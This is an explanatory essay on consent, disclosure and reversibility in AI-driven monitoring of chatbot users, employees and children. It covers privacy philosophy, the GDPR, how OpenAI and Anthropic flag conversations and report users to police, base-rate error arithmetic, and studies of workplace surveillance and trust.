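# Consent and reversibility in AI monitoring of users, employees and minors

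## What counts as monitoring, consent and reversal

In AI monitoring, software repeatedly collects and analyzes what a person says or does, for someone who may act on the results. Chatbot companies scan users' conversations, employers record activity on work computers, and schools and parents use programs that scan what children write. The software automatically marks, or flags, messages and actions that may need review, but it usually doesn't make the final decision. A flagged case may then go to a human reviewer, a manager, a parent or the police, a step called escalation. Much of the argument about these systems concerns what the monitored person knew and agreed to, and how much they can undo if they change their mind.

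The moral questions about monitoring predate software. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* begins its history with the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a supervisor in a central tower could see into every cell but the inmates could not see him. Bentham expected the inmates to behave as though the supervisor were always watching, because they could never tell when he was. Unlike the supervisor, a computer can collect nearly everything, keep it indefinitely and let someone search it years later for a purpose nobody had in mind at the start.

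Three invented cases make the differences easier to see.

Most nights, an adult tells a chatbot about his drinking and his marriage. He ticked a box when he opened the account. The company's software reads each conversation for signs of danger or misuse, and an employee may read the ones it flags.

An insurance clerk works from home on her employer's laptop. A program takes a screenshot every few minutes and sends her manager a daily summary of how she spent her time.

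A mother has installed an app on her 14-year-old son's phone. The app scans his messages and alerts her when it finds words that suggest drugs, bullying or self-harm.

The chatbot case is not obviously monitoring, because software reads everyone's conversations and no human looks at most of them. Valerie Aston, in a doctoral thesis on the policing of protest, distinguishes surveillance from merely seeing someone by its purpose, such as control or protection, and the company does have a purpose. *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) holds that data mining breaches privacy as soon as a person becomes involved, so the doubtful case is a conversation that nobody opens. That conversation is still monitored in the sense used here, because the company can open it and act on it whenever a flag or a change of policy gives it a reason to.

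### Four situations

The clerk's screenshots might be identical whether the monitoring is covert, disclosed, consented to or reversible. It is covert if her employer installs the program without telling her. If the staff handbook mentions that the company records screens, the monitoring is disclosed, but she still hasn't agreed to it. She consents if her manager explains the program, asks whether she will accept it and would accept a refusal, and she says yes. Her consent doesn't settle whether the monitoring is reversible. It is reversible if, six months later, she can switch the program off without being penalized.

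People often confuse these, most commonly by treating a published policy as an agreement. The chatbot user ticked a box, so the company can point to something that looks like consent, but he may not know that an employee could read what he writes. In the boy's case, the confusion is about who agreed. His mother chose the app and accepted its terms, but if nobody has told him about it, the monitoring is still covert for him.

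British law instead defines covert surveillance by the watcher's intentions and actions. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, as Aston explains, surveillance is covert when it is carried out in a manner "calculated to ensure" that its subjects are unaware of it, so whether they actually know does not settle the matter. Police who read someone's social media posts may therefore fall outside the legal category even though the person posting has no idea. An employer who neither hides its monitoring nor mentions it is in much the same position. For questions of consent, the useful test is what the watched person has been told, and by that test both are covert.

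Disclosure can also be partial. Aston, drawing on the intelligence scholar Peter Gill, describes surveillance as a chain of steps: choosing a target, collecting information, analyzing it, sharing the results and acting on them. Only the collection is visible. The clerk may see a recording icon on her screen all day without knowing about the score the program computes or who reads it.

Apart from avoiding complaints, watchers have a reason to prefer secrecy because monitoring that people know about reveals little about their character. It can deter them, but they may simply be conforming, a point the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes about prisons, schools and workplaces. A mother who wants her son to stay away from drugs might do best to tell him about the monitoring app, but telling him defeats the purpose if she wants to find out what he does when he thinks nobody is looking.

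### Whether secret monitoring wrongs someone who never finds out

Gerald Foos, a motel owner who spied on his guests, told the journalist Gay Talese that he had done no harm because the guests never knew. The philosopher David Boonin (2017) reads this defence as relying on the adage that what you don't know can't hurt you, which he disputes. Employers and parents who monitor in secret usually have better motives, but they can offer the same defence.

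The philosopher Stanley Benn published the best-known argument against it in 1971. His essay, reprinted as *Privacy, freedom, and respect for persons* (1984), opens by separating two senses of "private". A couple who slip into the bushes act in private only if nobody sees them. A person's private affairs are private in a second sense: others ought not to pry into them without consent, and they stay private even when someone does. The boy's messages are private in this second sense, even when his mother's app reads them.

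Benn's case against secret observation starts from respect for persons, which means treating someone as a chooser with their own projects and their own view of their situation. People choose in light of what they believe about their situation, including whether anyone is watching. Benn observes, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy*, that having to see your own conduct through another person's eyes can change what you take yourself to be doing. A secret watcher changes the person's situation and hides the change, so the person keeps choosing on a false belief that the watcher is content to leave uncorrected. This fails to respect the person even if they never find out and are never distressed by it.

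The chatbot user, for example, writes about his drinking because he thinks of the chat window as something like a diary. If he had known that an employee might read it, he might have written less, spoken to a doctor, or gone ahead anyway. The company made that decision for him without his knowing there was one to make.

Disclosure resolves this complaint but not Benn's other one, that a person who is watched has to see herself through the watcher's eyes. The clerk may feel this more strongly once she knows about the screenshots.

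The view opposed to Benn's is that only felt or material harm counts. *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* discusses a stranger who has intimate photographs of a woman. On this account, the invasion does her no practical harm, but it may upset her, and the upset is a real harm even if it has no rational basis. If the stranger blackmails her or publishes the pictures, she has a different and stronger grievance. Taken a little further, this reasoning implies that a watcher who is never discovered and never acts on what they see gives nobody grounds for complaint.

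Lowry Pressly, writing in the magazine *The Point*, thinks this is wrong about intrusions the victim never discovers. Most people would agree that a hacker has acted wrongly, but Pressly wants to explain why the intrusion is also bad for the victim. Pressly argues that who someone is depends partly on how others see them, which is why people keep most of their thoughts to themselves and behave differently at work and at home. An intruder interferes with that even if the victim never feels it. This complaint doesn't require a distinct right to privacy. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson denied that such a right exists but still held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people have a right not to be listened to.

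The harm view also permits less secret monitoring than it seems to. A voyeur may do nothing more than watch, but monitoring is by definition done for someone who may act on it. If the clerk's manager passes her over for promotion because of a summary she has never seen, she has suffered a material loss, and not knowing the cause makes it harder to contest. Cases in which the watching changes nothing are useful for testing principles but probably rare in offices. Benn's argument supports only a strong presumption against secrecy, which other reasons can sometimes defeat. The police do not ask suspects for permission, and a mother who fears that her son is about to hurt himself has a kind of reason that the clerk's employer lacks.

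This disagreement determines what researchers can conclude from an experiment about feelings. Suppose they monitor one group secretly, monitor a second openly and leave a third alone, then ask everyone about stress and trust. The secretly monitored group should answer much like the people left alone, since as far as they know nobody is watching them. Someone who counts only felt or material harm can conclude that secret monitoring does no harm if nothing leaks and nobody acts on what was collected. Benn would conclude from the same answers that the deception worked. The researchers could reveal the secret monitoring and ask again, but they would then be measuring how people react to discovering it.

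Experiments can test one part of Benn's argument, the assumption that people take being watched into account when they choose. If people who know about the monitoring write less or ask different questions, then keeping it secret denies others a real decision. Secret monitoring is still deceptive if those who know carry on exactly as before, but the deception matters somewhat less.

Covert monitoring also affects people who might not be monitored at all. In a 1983 ruling on a census law, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that people who cannot tell who knows what about them may lose some of their freedom to plan and decide for themselves. Once covert monitoring is common enough for everyone to suspect it, people feel that suspicion, and researchers can measure it.

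### Why notice is not consent

Telling the clerk about the program ends the deception but does not give her employer permission. A notice gives the watched person information, whereas consent is something that person does, and it changes what the watcher may do. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe consent as a gateway that allows access to something otherwise protected, and they warn against confusing it with clicking "I agree". A fair test is whether saying no would have changed what happened. If not, the person only received a notice.

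Supermarket shoppers who take a loyalty card let the store track their purchases in return for discounts, and few mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that customers without a card might object strongly if they learned that the store had been tracking them too, through their credit cards. A sign at the entrance would change this from covert to disclosed monitoring, but those customers still would not have agreed to it as cardholders did.

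The conditions of valid consent come from medicine, which adopted them late. The Hippocratic tradition advised physicians to hide most things from the patient. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to wartime medical atrocities, helped to reverse that attitude, and since the 1970s, as Pistilli and Trevelin recount, writers on bioethics have asked for adequate information, a person with the capacity to decide, and a voluntary choice. Good practice adds a fourth condition, checking that the person has understood. The handbook chapter *Respect for Persons* treats valid consent as an exercise of a research participant's rights of autonomy. A signature alone is therefore worth little, because a person who signs when one of the conditions is missing has not exercised those rights.

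Each of the three cases raises doubts about a different condition for consent. The chatbot user was informed in the sense that he could have read the terms. But he may not have understood that "we may review conversations" covered what he would type at two in the morning, and a company that never checks cannot know whether he did. His competence may also be in doubt if he is drunk or desperate when the monitoring matters most.

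The boy's age complicates consent. His mother can give permission on his behalf, but researchers who work with children commonly seek the child's own agreement too, called assent. If she installs an app without telling him, he cannot assent to it. The clerk may be competent and fully understand the program but still not be free to refuse, because the person asking also decides whether she keeps her job.

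### Withdrawing consent, and what remains

Unlike an operation, monitoring has no set end, so the right to withdraw consent matters more. The main legal statement of this right is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, of which the United Kingdom has its own version. Under *Article 7 Conditions for consent*, an organisation that relies on consent must be able to show that the person gave it. A request for consent inside a longer document must be clearly separate from other matters and use clear and plain language. The person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

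According to the law firm Bird & Bird, organisations will in practice have to let people withdraw consent at least through the same medium in which they gave it. If the chatbot user agreed by ticking a box on a website, the company cannot require him to withdraw by letter. If the company relies on consent both to scan his conversations for safety and to train a new model on them, it also needs separate consent for each purpose.

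That last condition matters a good deal. European law has never made consent the only ground for using personal data, as Pistilli and Trevelin point out, and an organisation that relies on another ground does not owe anyone an easy way to withdraw a consent it never sought. The rule also looks forward. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so the chatbot user could untick his box in a second and leave a year of conversations behind him, some of them perhaps already part of a model's training. How far the effects of monitoring can be undone, its reversibility, is a question with four layers:

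- Collection: the program stops recording.
- Records: whoever holds the material already gathered deletes it, copies included.
- Trained models: the developer removes the influence of the person's data from any model that learned from them.
- Consequences: someone repairs what the monitoring led to, such as a dismissal or a visit from the police.

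## How AI companies watch conversations and act on what they find

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have both published descriptions of how they monitor conversations, and their processes are broadly similar. Software checks conversations and flags some of them. Employees review the flagged conversations, and the company may then warn the user or close the account. In a small number of cases, it also contacts someone outside the company, such as the police.

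### From a message to a flag

AI companies do much of their monitoring with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as threats or spam. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several of them running at once, each checking for one kind of harm during the conversation. OpenAI also uses classifiers, along with blocklists and hash matching, which turns a file into a short code and compares it with the codes of known illegal material.

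Classifiers have trouble telling a threat from other talk about violence. People ask about shootings in the news, write crime novels and say things in anger. As OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out, a single message may also look harmless when a long conversation, or several conversations, can suggest something worse. Software that looks for such patterns should make fewer mistakes about single sentences, but it has to process more of what a person has written.

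Some responses to suspected misuse are automated. If a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add to Claude's instructions to change its answer. In a narrow set of cases, it stops Claude from answering at all. The company may also temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules. Anthropic acknowledges in *Our Approach to User Safety* that these filters produce both false positives and false negatives.

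### What reviewers can do

At OpenAI, trained staff assess a flagged conversation along with the surrounding messages and any relevant pattern in the user's behavior over time. They may dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. If the violation is serious enough for a ban, the company closes all of the user's accounts. The user can appeal.

When a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against set criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user has not specified a target, a method and a time.

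OpenAI treats suicidal users differently. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that the company said in 2025 it did not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Adults can now name a friend or relative for ChatGPT to alert instead, and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes the procedure. The contact has a week to accept the invitation. If the software detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and staff review the conversation before any alert goes out. OpenAI aims to finish that review in under an hour, IT Brief Australia reports. The contact learns only that suicide came up in a worrying way and never sees the conversation. Parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's can also receive alerts.

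Choosing a trusted contact is the closest the process comes to consent. The user picks who receives the alert, knows in advance what that person will learn, and gets a warning before the alert is sent. But the choice covers only the alert, and naming no contact does not turn off the scanning.

Account bans are far more common than calls to the police. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11 for every 100 appeals. In the previous six months, it overturned 1,700 bans on 52,000 appeals, or about 3 per 100. Neither figure measures how often bans for threats are wrong, because the bans cover every kind of violation, including using Claude in a region where Anthropic does not offer it, and there were only about 35 appeals for every 1,000 bans. Some of the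 people who did not appeal presumably had no case, and others may not have thought it worth the trouble.

### What the user learns and what the company keeps

Users learn about the scanning from general policies, if they read them. In 2025, OpenAI mentioned in the middle of a long blog post about mental health that it scanned conversations and might report some to the police. Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, described an angry reaction, which suggests that many users had not known.

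What users learn after that depends on the action the company takes. A banned user finds out when the account stops working. A user with a trusted contact gets the warning described above. Anthropic does not mention notifying users when a classifier changes Claude's answer. OpenAI does not mention notifying them when staff read a conversation for signs of violence and decide that it is harmless, so a user may never know that staff read it.

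The rules are stricter when the police approach the company first. Under OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2025), American police need a search warrant or its equivalent to obtain the content of a user's conversations, except in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. OpenAI tells the user before it hands anything over, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. Neither protection applies when OpenAI itself decides to approach the police, because both the warrant requirement and the promise of notice cover only government demands.

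Anthropic's test for sharing personal data with the police is broader than OpenAI's, which requires an imminent and credible risk. Anthropic's privacy policy, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, says it may share the data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Harm to property alone can be enough, and the quoted wording does not require the danger to be imminent. Anthropic applies a narrower test to emergency requests from police, which must involve a danger of death or serious physical injury.

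An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), attacked the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. The policy's grounds for sharing data include dealing with fraud or other illegal activity and enforcing Anthropic's own terms. Users who relied on the company's summary, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, would have learned only that Anthropic had "added clarity around when data may be shared with third parties". That sentence notifies users of the change, but they could read it without realizing that a conversation might be passed to law enforcement.

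How long a company keeps a conversation depends heavily on whether its software has flagged it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a conversation from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it. If automated systems have flagged the conversation as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The document lists no exception for flags that a reviewer later rejects. Anthropic could therefore keep a score for five years after deleting the conversation needed to check it. Separately, if users let Anthropic train models on their conversations, it keeps those conversations for up to five years, and what deletion can achieve after training is a further problem.

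### Analysis that reports only patterns

The same companies study conversations in bulk to find out what people use chatbots for. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data to show that the longer people have used ChatGPT, the more often they use it and the more kinds of tasks they use it for. Anthropic has a tool that groups conversations into broad topics, and its researchers have used it to study Claude's emotional effects on users.

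In an analysis of this kind, what the chatbot user wrote about his marriage might add one to a count of conversations about relationships. Software still processes his words, and he may mind that. But the finding is about a group, and an employee who reads it has no reason to open his account or call anyone.

Producing statistics from conversations can involve much the same techniques as monitoring an individual, but the results are used differently. Anthropic also uses software that summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries to identify accounts whose activity looks harmful only when taken together, such as those running automated influence campaigns. Anthropic can then act against those accounts.

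### Why most flags for rare threats are wrong

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 100 of whom are planning violence. Suppose also that its monitoring software detects 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Real systems may do better or worse.

- Correct flags: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False flags: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 90 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 8%

The software wrongly flags only one harmless user in a thousand, yet roughly 92% of the people it flags are harmless, because harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by about 10,000 to one. If only ten users in a million were planning violence, the software would flag nine of them along with about 1,000 harmless users, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

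Repeated checking raises a person's chance of being falsely flagged. If the 0.1% error rate applies to each conversation instead of each user, and the errors are independent, someone who has had 100 conversations has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false flag. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a person who often writes about dark subjects will set off the same classifier repeatedly. Fewer people would then be falsely flagged, but each of them would be flagged more often.

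Human review would give companies a much better basis for calling the police. If reviewers cleared 95% of the false flags and passed on 90% of the real ones, they would refer 81 dangerous users and about 50 harmless ones. About 62% of referrals would then be correct, compared with 8% without review. But reviewers would also dismiss nine real threats, in addition to the ten the software missed, and employees would read the conversations of about 1,000 people who were planning nothing. If data mining breaches privacy once a person becomes involved, review intrudes on all of these people to protect most of them from the police.

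### Errors in both directions

At the end of September 2026, sheriff's deputies in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic reported her conversation with Claude. According to Constantin's summary of the arrest report, she wrote on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the statements, and a review team read them and informed law enforcement. Court records list a felony charge, filed on 30 September, under a state law against written or electronic threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The sheriff said she later described using AI like a "diary". Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, took this to mean that she did not know Anthropic's employees could read what she wrote.

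Nobody can yet say whether this flag was right. A named target and a new gun are strong grounds for concern, and reviewers would have struggled to justify ignoring them. But an arrest does not show that she would have attacked anyone, and even a conviction might not, because the law punishes making the threat. If she never meant it, then Anthropic's report led to a felony charge for something like a diary entry. Such false positives are hard to recognize because once the police step in, nobody can observe what the person would have done otherwise.

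A Brazilian case raises the same doubt. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), citing a press report, says that OpenAI passed information about a 36-year-old farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. Investigators accused the man of using ChatGPT over two months to talk about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators had less context than OpenAI's reviewers, who assess the conversation around a flagged message.

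The best-known case of a company not reporting a user to the police preceded the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025 but had not told the police. The province sued the company in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) describes the allegation that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) covers other lawsuits, which blame the company's global affairs team. OpenAI denies their claims.

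Whatever the courts decide about who overruled whom, the software flagged this user, and the failure, if there was one, came when people decided how to respond. Scanning more conversations would not have helped. A lower threshold for calling the police might have, though nearly eight months passed between the flag and the attack, and what the police could have done in June 2025 is uncertain. A lower threshold would also have sent the police to users who looked equally alarming that month but went on to hurt nobody, so it matters how many of them there were.

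Missed threats attract more attention than false alarms. After an attack, journalists and lawyers look for the flag that somebody ignored, but when an employee reads a harmless conversation, the user doesn't know there is anything to complain about. A company that responds to public criticism will therefore tend to report more people, whether or not the extra reports are accurate.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said they helped disrupt violent plots. Rijo notes that the company did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including particular figures. To judge the referrals, outsiders would need at least the number of flags, the number that reviewers dismissed and what happened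 to the people reported. British Columbia is asking for a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

### Whether safety monitoring has to be compulsory

Anthropic lets people refuse to have their conversations used for training, but neither company describes a setting that would let an ordinary user refuse the safety checks. The usual justification is that people planning violence would be the first to refuse, so voluntary monitoring would miss the people it was meant to find.

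The strength of this argument depends on how many dangerous users would opt out, which is hard to measure. In the illustrative example, suppose that half of the dangerous users opt out but only 5% of the others do. The software then flags 45 dangerous people instead of 90, while false flags fall only from about 1,000 to about 950. The monitoring would lose half its value and remain almost as intrusive. If dangerous users opt out at the same 5% rate as everyone else, the software still flags about 86 of them, so making monitoring compulsory gains very little.

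The known cases are poor evidence of whether dangerous people take precautions against scanning. The Florida woman and the Tumbler Ridge shooter both came to the companies' attention because they wrote about violence on services that scanned what they typed. Anyone who avoided the scanning would be missing from the record.

Compulsory monitoring is also easy to evade. A person determined to opt out could keep his plans to himself or discuss them with a different chatbot, and Wilkins suggests that the number of chatbots may already defeat attempts to prevent attacks in this way. Compulsion therefore adds protection mainly against people who would turn monitoring off if they could, but would not change services or watch what they type. There may be a fair number of them, because people don't always plan carefully before acting on violent feelings. Still, compulsory monitoring works best on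 people who don't realize it exists. A company that made its scanning impossible to overlook would probably catch fewer of them, which gives it a reason to keep the disclosure vague.

Whatever protection remains has to be weighed against the effect on everyone else. The man who writes about his drinking and his marriage may become less frank if he thinks an employee could read it, and he could lose help as well as comfort. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people in distress to crisis services and encourage them to contact professionals or people they trust. Someone who is frightened by his own violent thoughts but doesn't mention them gets none of that help, and the company has nothing to flag. Lost candor could therefore make monitoring less effective at preventing violence.

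The reply that nobody has to use a particular chatbot is hard to reconcile with the main argument for compulsory scanning. If a person seeking help can easily find a good service that does not scan, so can someone planning an attack, and compulsory scanning at one company achieves little. If the person seeking help cannot find one, their continued use of the service is weak evidence that they accept the scanning. The two cases differ somewhat, since an attacker may act on impulse while a person seeking help may have time to look around. But a company that relies on alternatives being scarce for its monitoring to work should not also cite those alternatives as proof of consent. It would do better to argue openly that the monitoring is necessary. OpenAI already does something like this for trusted contacts' personal details, which in some countries it processes on the legal ground of its legitimate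 interests in safety.

The argument from necessity, even if it succeeds, justifies only some of what the companies do. It concerns people who may hurt others, so it gives no obvious reason to impose suicide alerts on adults who have not asked for them. OpenAI leaves its trusted-contact alerts optional. The argument also does not show that staff must read every flagged conversation or that a company must keep the results for years.

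Anthropic scans more narrowly for images of child sexual abuse. It compares the codes of uploaded images with those of known illegal ones, so an ordinary photograph does not match. This method accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organization that collects them. Threats cannot be detected as precisely, because no catalogue of known threats exists and the same sentence may be a plan, a joke or a line of dialogue, depending on who writes it. Software has to interpret the sentence, which usually means examining the messages around it.

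For threats, limiting what follows the scan is more practical. A company could let the chatbot respond first and send a conversation to staff only when the signs are strong, although raising that threshold would miss some real cases. It could also delete dismissed flags sooner than confirmed ones. Deleting them immediately would be risky, because a flag that seems minor in June may look different beside another in January. That is a reason to keep the conversation for months, but hardly a reason to keep a score for seven years.

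Companies could also tell people afterwards that an employee had read their conversation and found no cause for concern. They would have to leave out anyone still under investigation, to avoid warning someone who is planning an attack. Telling the rest seems to carry little safety risk, though some would find the message upsetting. In the illustrative example, it would reach about 950 people who at present might never learn that a stranger had read what they wrote.

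## Secret and disclosed monitoring: what the experiments found

Telling someone that an employee has read their conversation might reassure them or put them off the service. Researchers have mostly studied such reactions at work, where employers have used software to record people's performance since the 1980s, a practice called electronic performance monitoring. The evidence favors openness, but much of it comes from comparing employers who explain a lot with employers who explain a little. Very few researchers have compared disclosed monitoring with secret monitoring.

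### What the pooled workplace studies found

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined results from 73 samples, totaling 17,512 people, to estimate average effects. The samples came from journal articles, unpublished dissertations and conference papers. One analysis compared monitored people with unmonitored people. A second compared different kinds of monitoring, such as more and less intrusive ones, and produced the results on openness.

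They reported each result as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two things go together, and corrected it for measurement error. A worker whose feelings haven't changed may answer a questionnaire differently on Monday and on Friday, and this noise makes a real relationship look weaker. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect measurement. If the reliability is 0.80, an observed correlation of .20 becomes .20 ÷ √0.80, or about .22. The correction for perceived fairness was of this size.

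The table gives the corrected correlations between more transparent monitoring and several outcomes. The 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain each average is.

| Outcome | Studies | People | Corrected correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work attitudes overall | 13 | 3,559 | .24 | .10 to .39 |
| Perceived fairness | 8 | 2,495 | .22 | .04 to .41 |
| Job satisfaction | 4 | 1,070 | .38 | .05 to .71 |
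| Commitment to the employer | 6 | 1,451 | .29 | .06 to .52 |
| Feeling supported | 5 | 1,143 | .37 | .07 to .66 |
| Feeling that privacy was invaded | 3 | 1,471 | −.08 | −.20 to .03 |
| Performance overall | 5 | 864 | .10 | −.06 to .25 |

A correlation of .24 is modest but noticeable. Suppose half of a workforce had more transparent monitoring than the other half. If you picked one person at random from each half, the one with more transparent monitoring would have the better attitude about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if transparency made no difference.

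The results also vary widely around these averages. For work attitudes overall, Ravid and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −.06 and .55 in 80% of settings. An employer who explains its monitoring more fully could therefore see a large improvement or none. Sampling error and unreliable questionnaires account for only about 8% of the differences between these studies, so most of the variation must come from the workplaces, the monitoring or the way researchers studied them.

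Workers whose monitoring was more transparent felt only slightly less invaded, and the difference could be due to chance. Of the results, this is the least encouraging for the hope that openness will make monitoring acceptable. It is consistent with Benn's distinction between the wrong of deceiving someone and the burden of being watched, because explaining the monitoring removes only the deception.

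Ravid and colleagues define transparency as a scale that runs from telling people nothing about the monitoring to telling them every detail. In practice, most comparisons in these studies concern how much people were told. A clerk who knows only that her company "may record screens" has less transparent monitoring than one who knows how often the program takes a screenshot, who reads the summary, and why, but both know that the monitoring exists. The correlations are therefore good evidence for replacing a vague notice with a full one, but weaker evidence for replacing secrecy with a notice.

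The correlations also don't prove that the explanations caused the better attitudes. An employer that explains its monitoring may also pay on time and listen to complaints. In a survey, some of the resulting goodwill would look like an effect of transparency. Experiments that assign the explanation at random avoid this problem, but they usually last about an hour and put nobody's job at risk.

The 2020 tables have no pooled estimate of how transparency affects autonomy or trust, the two outcomes that matter most for consent. Only two studies measured its effect on stress, and only two measured its effect on how well people did their main tasks. The researchers considered two studies too few to pool. People felt less autonomy when monitoring was more invasive, with a correlation of −.22 across five studies. The correlation between autonomy and being monitored at all was −.12 across three studies,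 with an interval from −.33 to .10. Jeske and Santuzzi (2014) found a clearer relationship in a survey of 208 students with part-time jobs. Those whose employers monitored them electronically felt less in control and had worse attitudes to their work. But the survey did not compare secret with open monitoring, and it cannot rule out that employers monitor most closely the jobs that already allow little freedom.

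### The stress of being monitored

Monitoring tends to go with stress. Across 21 studies with 3,467 people, Ravid and colleagues found a corrected correlation of .19 between being monitored and stress or strain, a result that varied much less than their others. The correlation was about the same whether employers monitored people to judge their performance, for safety and administration, or for no stated reason. None of the studies measured stress when the stated purpose was to help employees learn, so that kind of monitoring may be less stressful.

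Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) pooled 94 samples covering 23,461 people in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. A smaller, earlier version of their analysis had linked monitoring to slightly better performance on people's main tasks, with a correlation of .11.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, reached similar conclusions from 70 samples. They had publicly registered a prediction that monitoring would improve performance, but the correlation was −.01. Monitoring also correlated with slightly more stress (.11), slightly lower job satisfaction (−.10) and slightly more counterproductive behavior (.09), such as deliberately working slowly or wasting the company's resources.

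The two teams must have drawn on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate ones. Their estimates for stress also differ. A correlation of .19 means that a monitored person would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored person about 61% of the time, and .11 means about 56%. Siegel and colleagues suspect that laboratory studies understate the effects in real jobs. In one experiment they mention, students spent five minutes putting wooden pegs in a box, which is very different from working for years under software that sends reports to your manager.

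These results complicate the case for disclosure, because a secretly monitored clerk would probably avoid this stress until she found out. Fuller explanations may reduce the problem. Kalischko and Riedl's review of 132 papers, *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (2021), lists five studies in which a comprehensive announcement weakened the effect of monitoring on stress. The review counts studies without weighing their size or quality, so it gives some reason to expect relief but can't show how much.

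### Comparing notice with no notice

Hovorka-Mead and colleagues (2002), in *Watching the Detectives*, compared how students in seasonal jobs reacted to electronic monitoring with and without advance notice. Students who had notice considered the monitoring fairer.

Students who got no advance notice could judge the monitoring only after learning of it some other way, so the comparison is between hearing about monitoring beforehand and hearing about it later. It still suggests that people find the same cameras or software less fair when their employer leaves them to find out afterwards.

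Trust has received less attention than fairness. Of the nine studies Kalischko and Riedl found on monitoring and trust, three reported a positive relationship, five a negative one and one no effect. One of the five concerns the effect of trust on monitoring, and found that managers who had little trust in their employees monitored them more. Kalischko and Riedl suggest that poor communication may do more damage than the technology, and they cite studies in which trust rose when employers announced the monitoring and its purpose in advance. This could plausibly explain the mixed results, but there are too few studies to establish it.

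*The reputational and ethical consequences of deceptive chatbot use* reports an experiment on another kind of concealment. Some participants learned that an organization used chatbots deceptively, others learned that it used them openly, and a third group received no information either way. People trusted the deceptive organization less than the open one. They considered it less ethical than the organization they had been told nothing about, but did not trust it measurably less. Openness may therefore have earned the organization trust that people do not give by default. The participants had no history with the organization, so the experiment may understate how betrayed someone would feel after confiding in a chatbot for a year.

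### What trust games add

Economists often study trust with a game in which one player risks money on another. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018) used a repeated version of this game to study how people behave when they know a check is coming. In the first study, 160 people played in fixed pairs. Each round, the first player received five points, worth ten cents each, and could pass some or all of them to the second player. Any points passed were quadrupled, and the second player then decided how many to return.

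For example, if the first player passed two points, the second received eight. If the second player then returned four, the first finished the round with seven points and the second with four, so both gained from the trust. But the second player could also keep all eight. The first player is roughly like an employer who gives staff access to company money and hopes they won't misuse it.

The first player saw what the second had returned only when a round was monitored. About 80% of rounds were monitored for some pairs, and about 40% for others. The researchers also varied whether the second player knew in advance that a round would be monitored. Each pair played at least ten rounds, with an 85% chance of another round each time after that, so that nobody could safely plan to cheat in the last one.

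When second players knew which rounds were monitored, they cooperated (returned more than the first player had passed) in 88% of monitored rounds and 35% of the others. First players responded much less to the difference, passing money in 94% of monitored rounds and 83% of unmonitored ones, even though they made no reliable profit on average in the unmonitored rounds. They seem to have taken good behavior under observation as a sign of good character.

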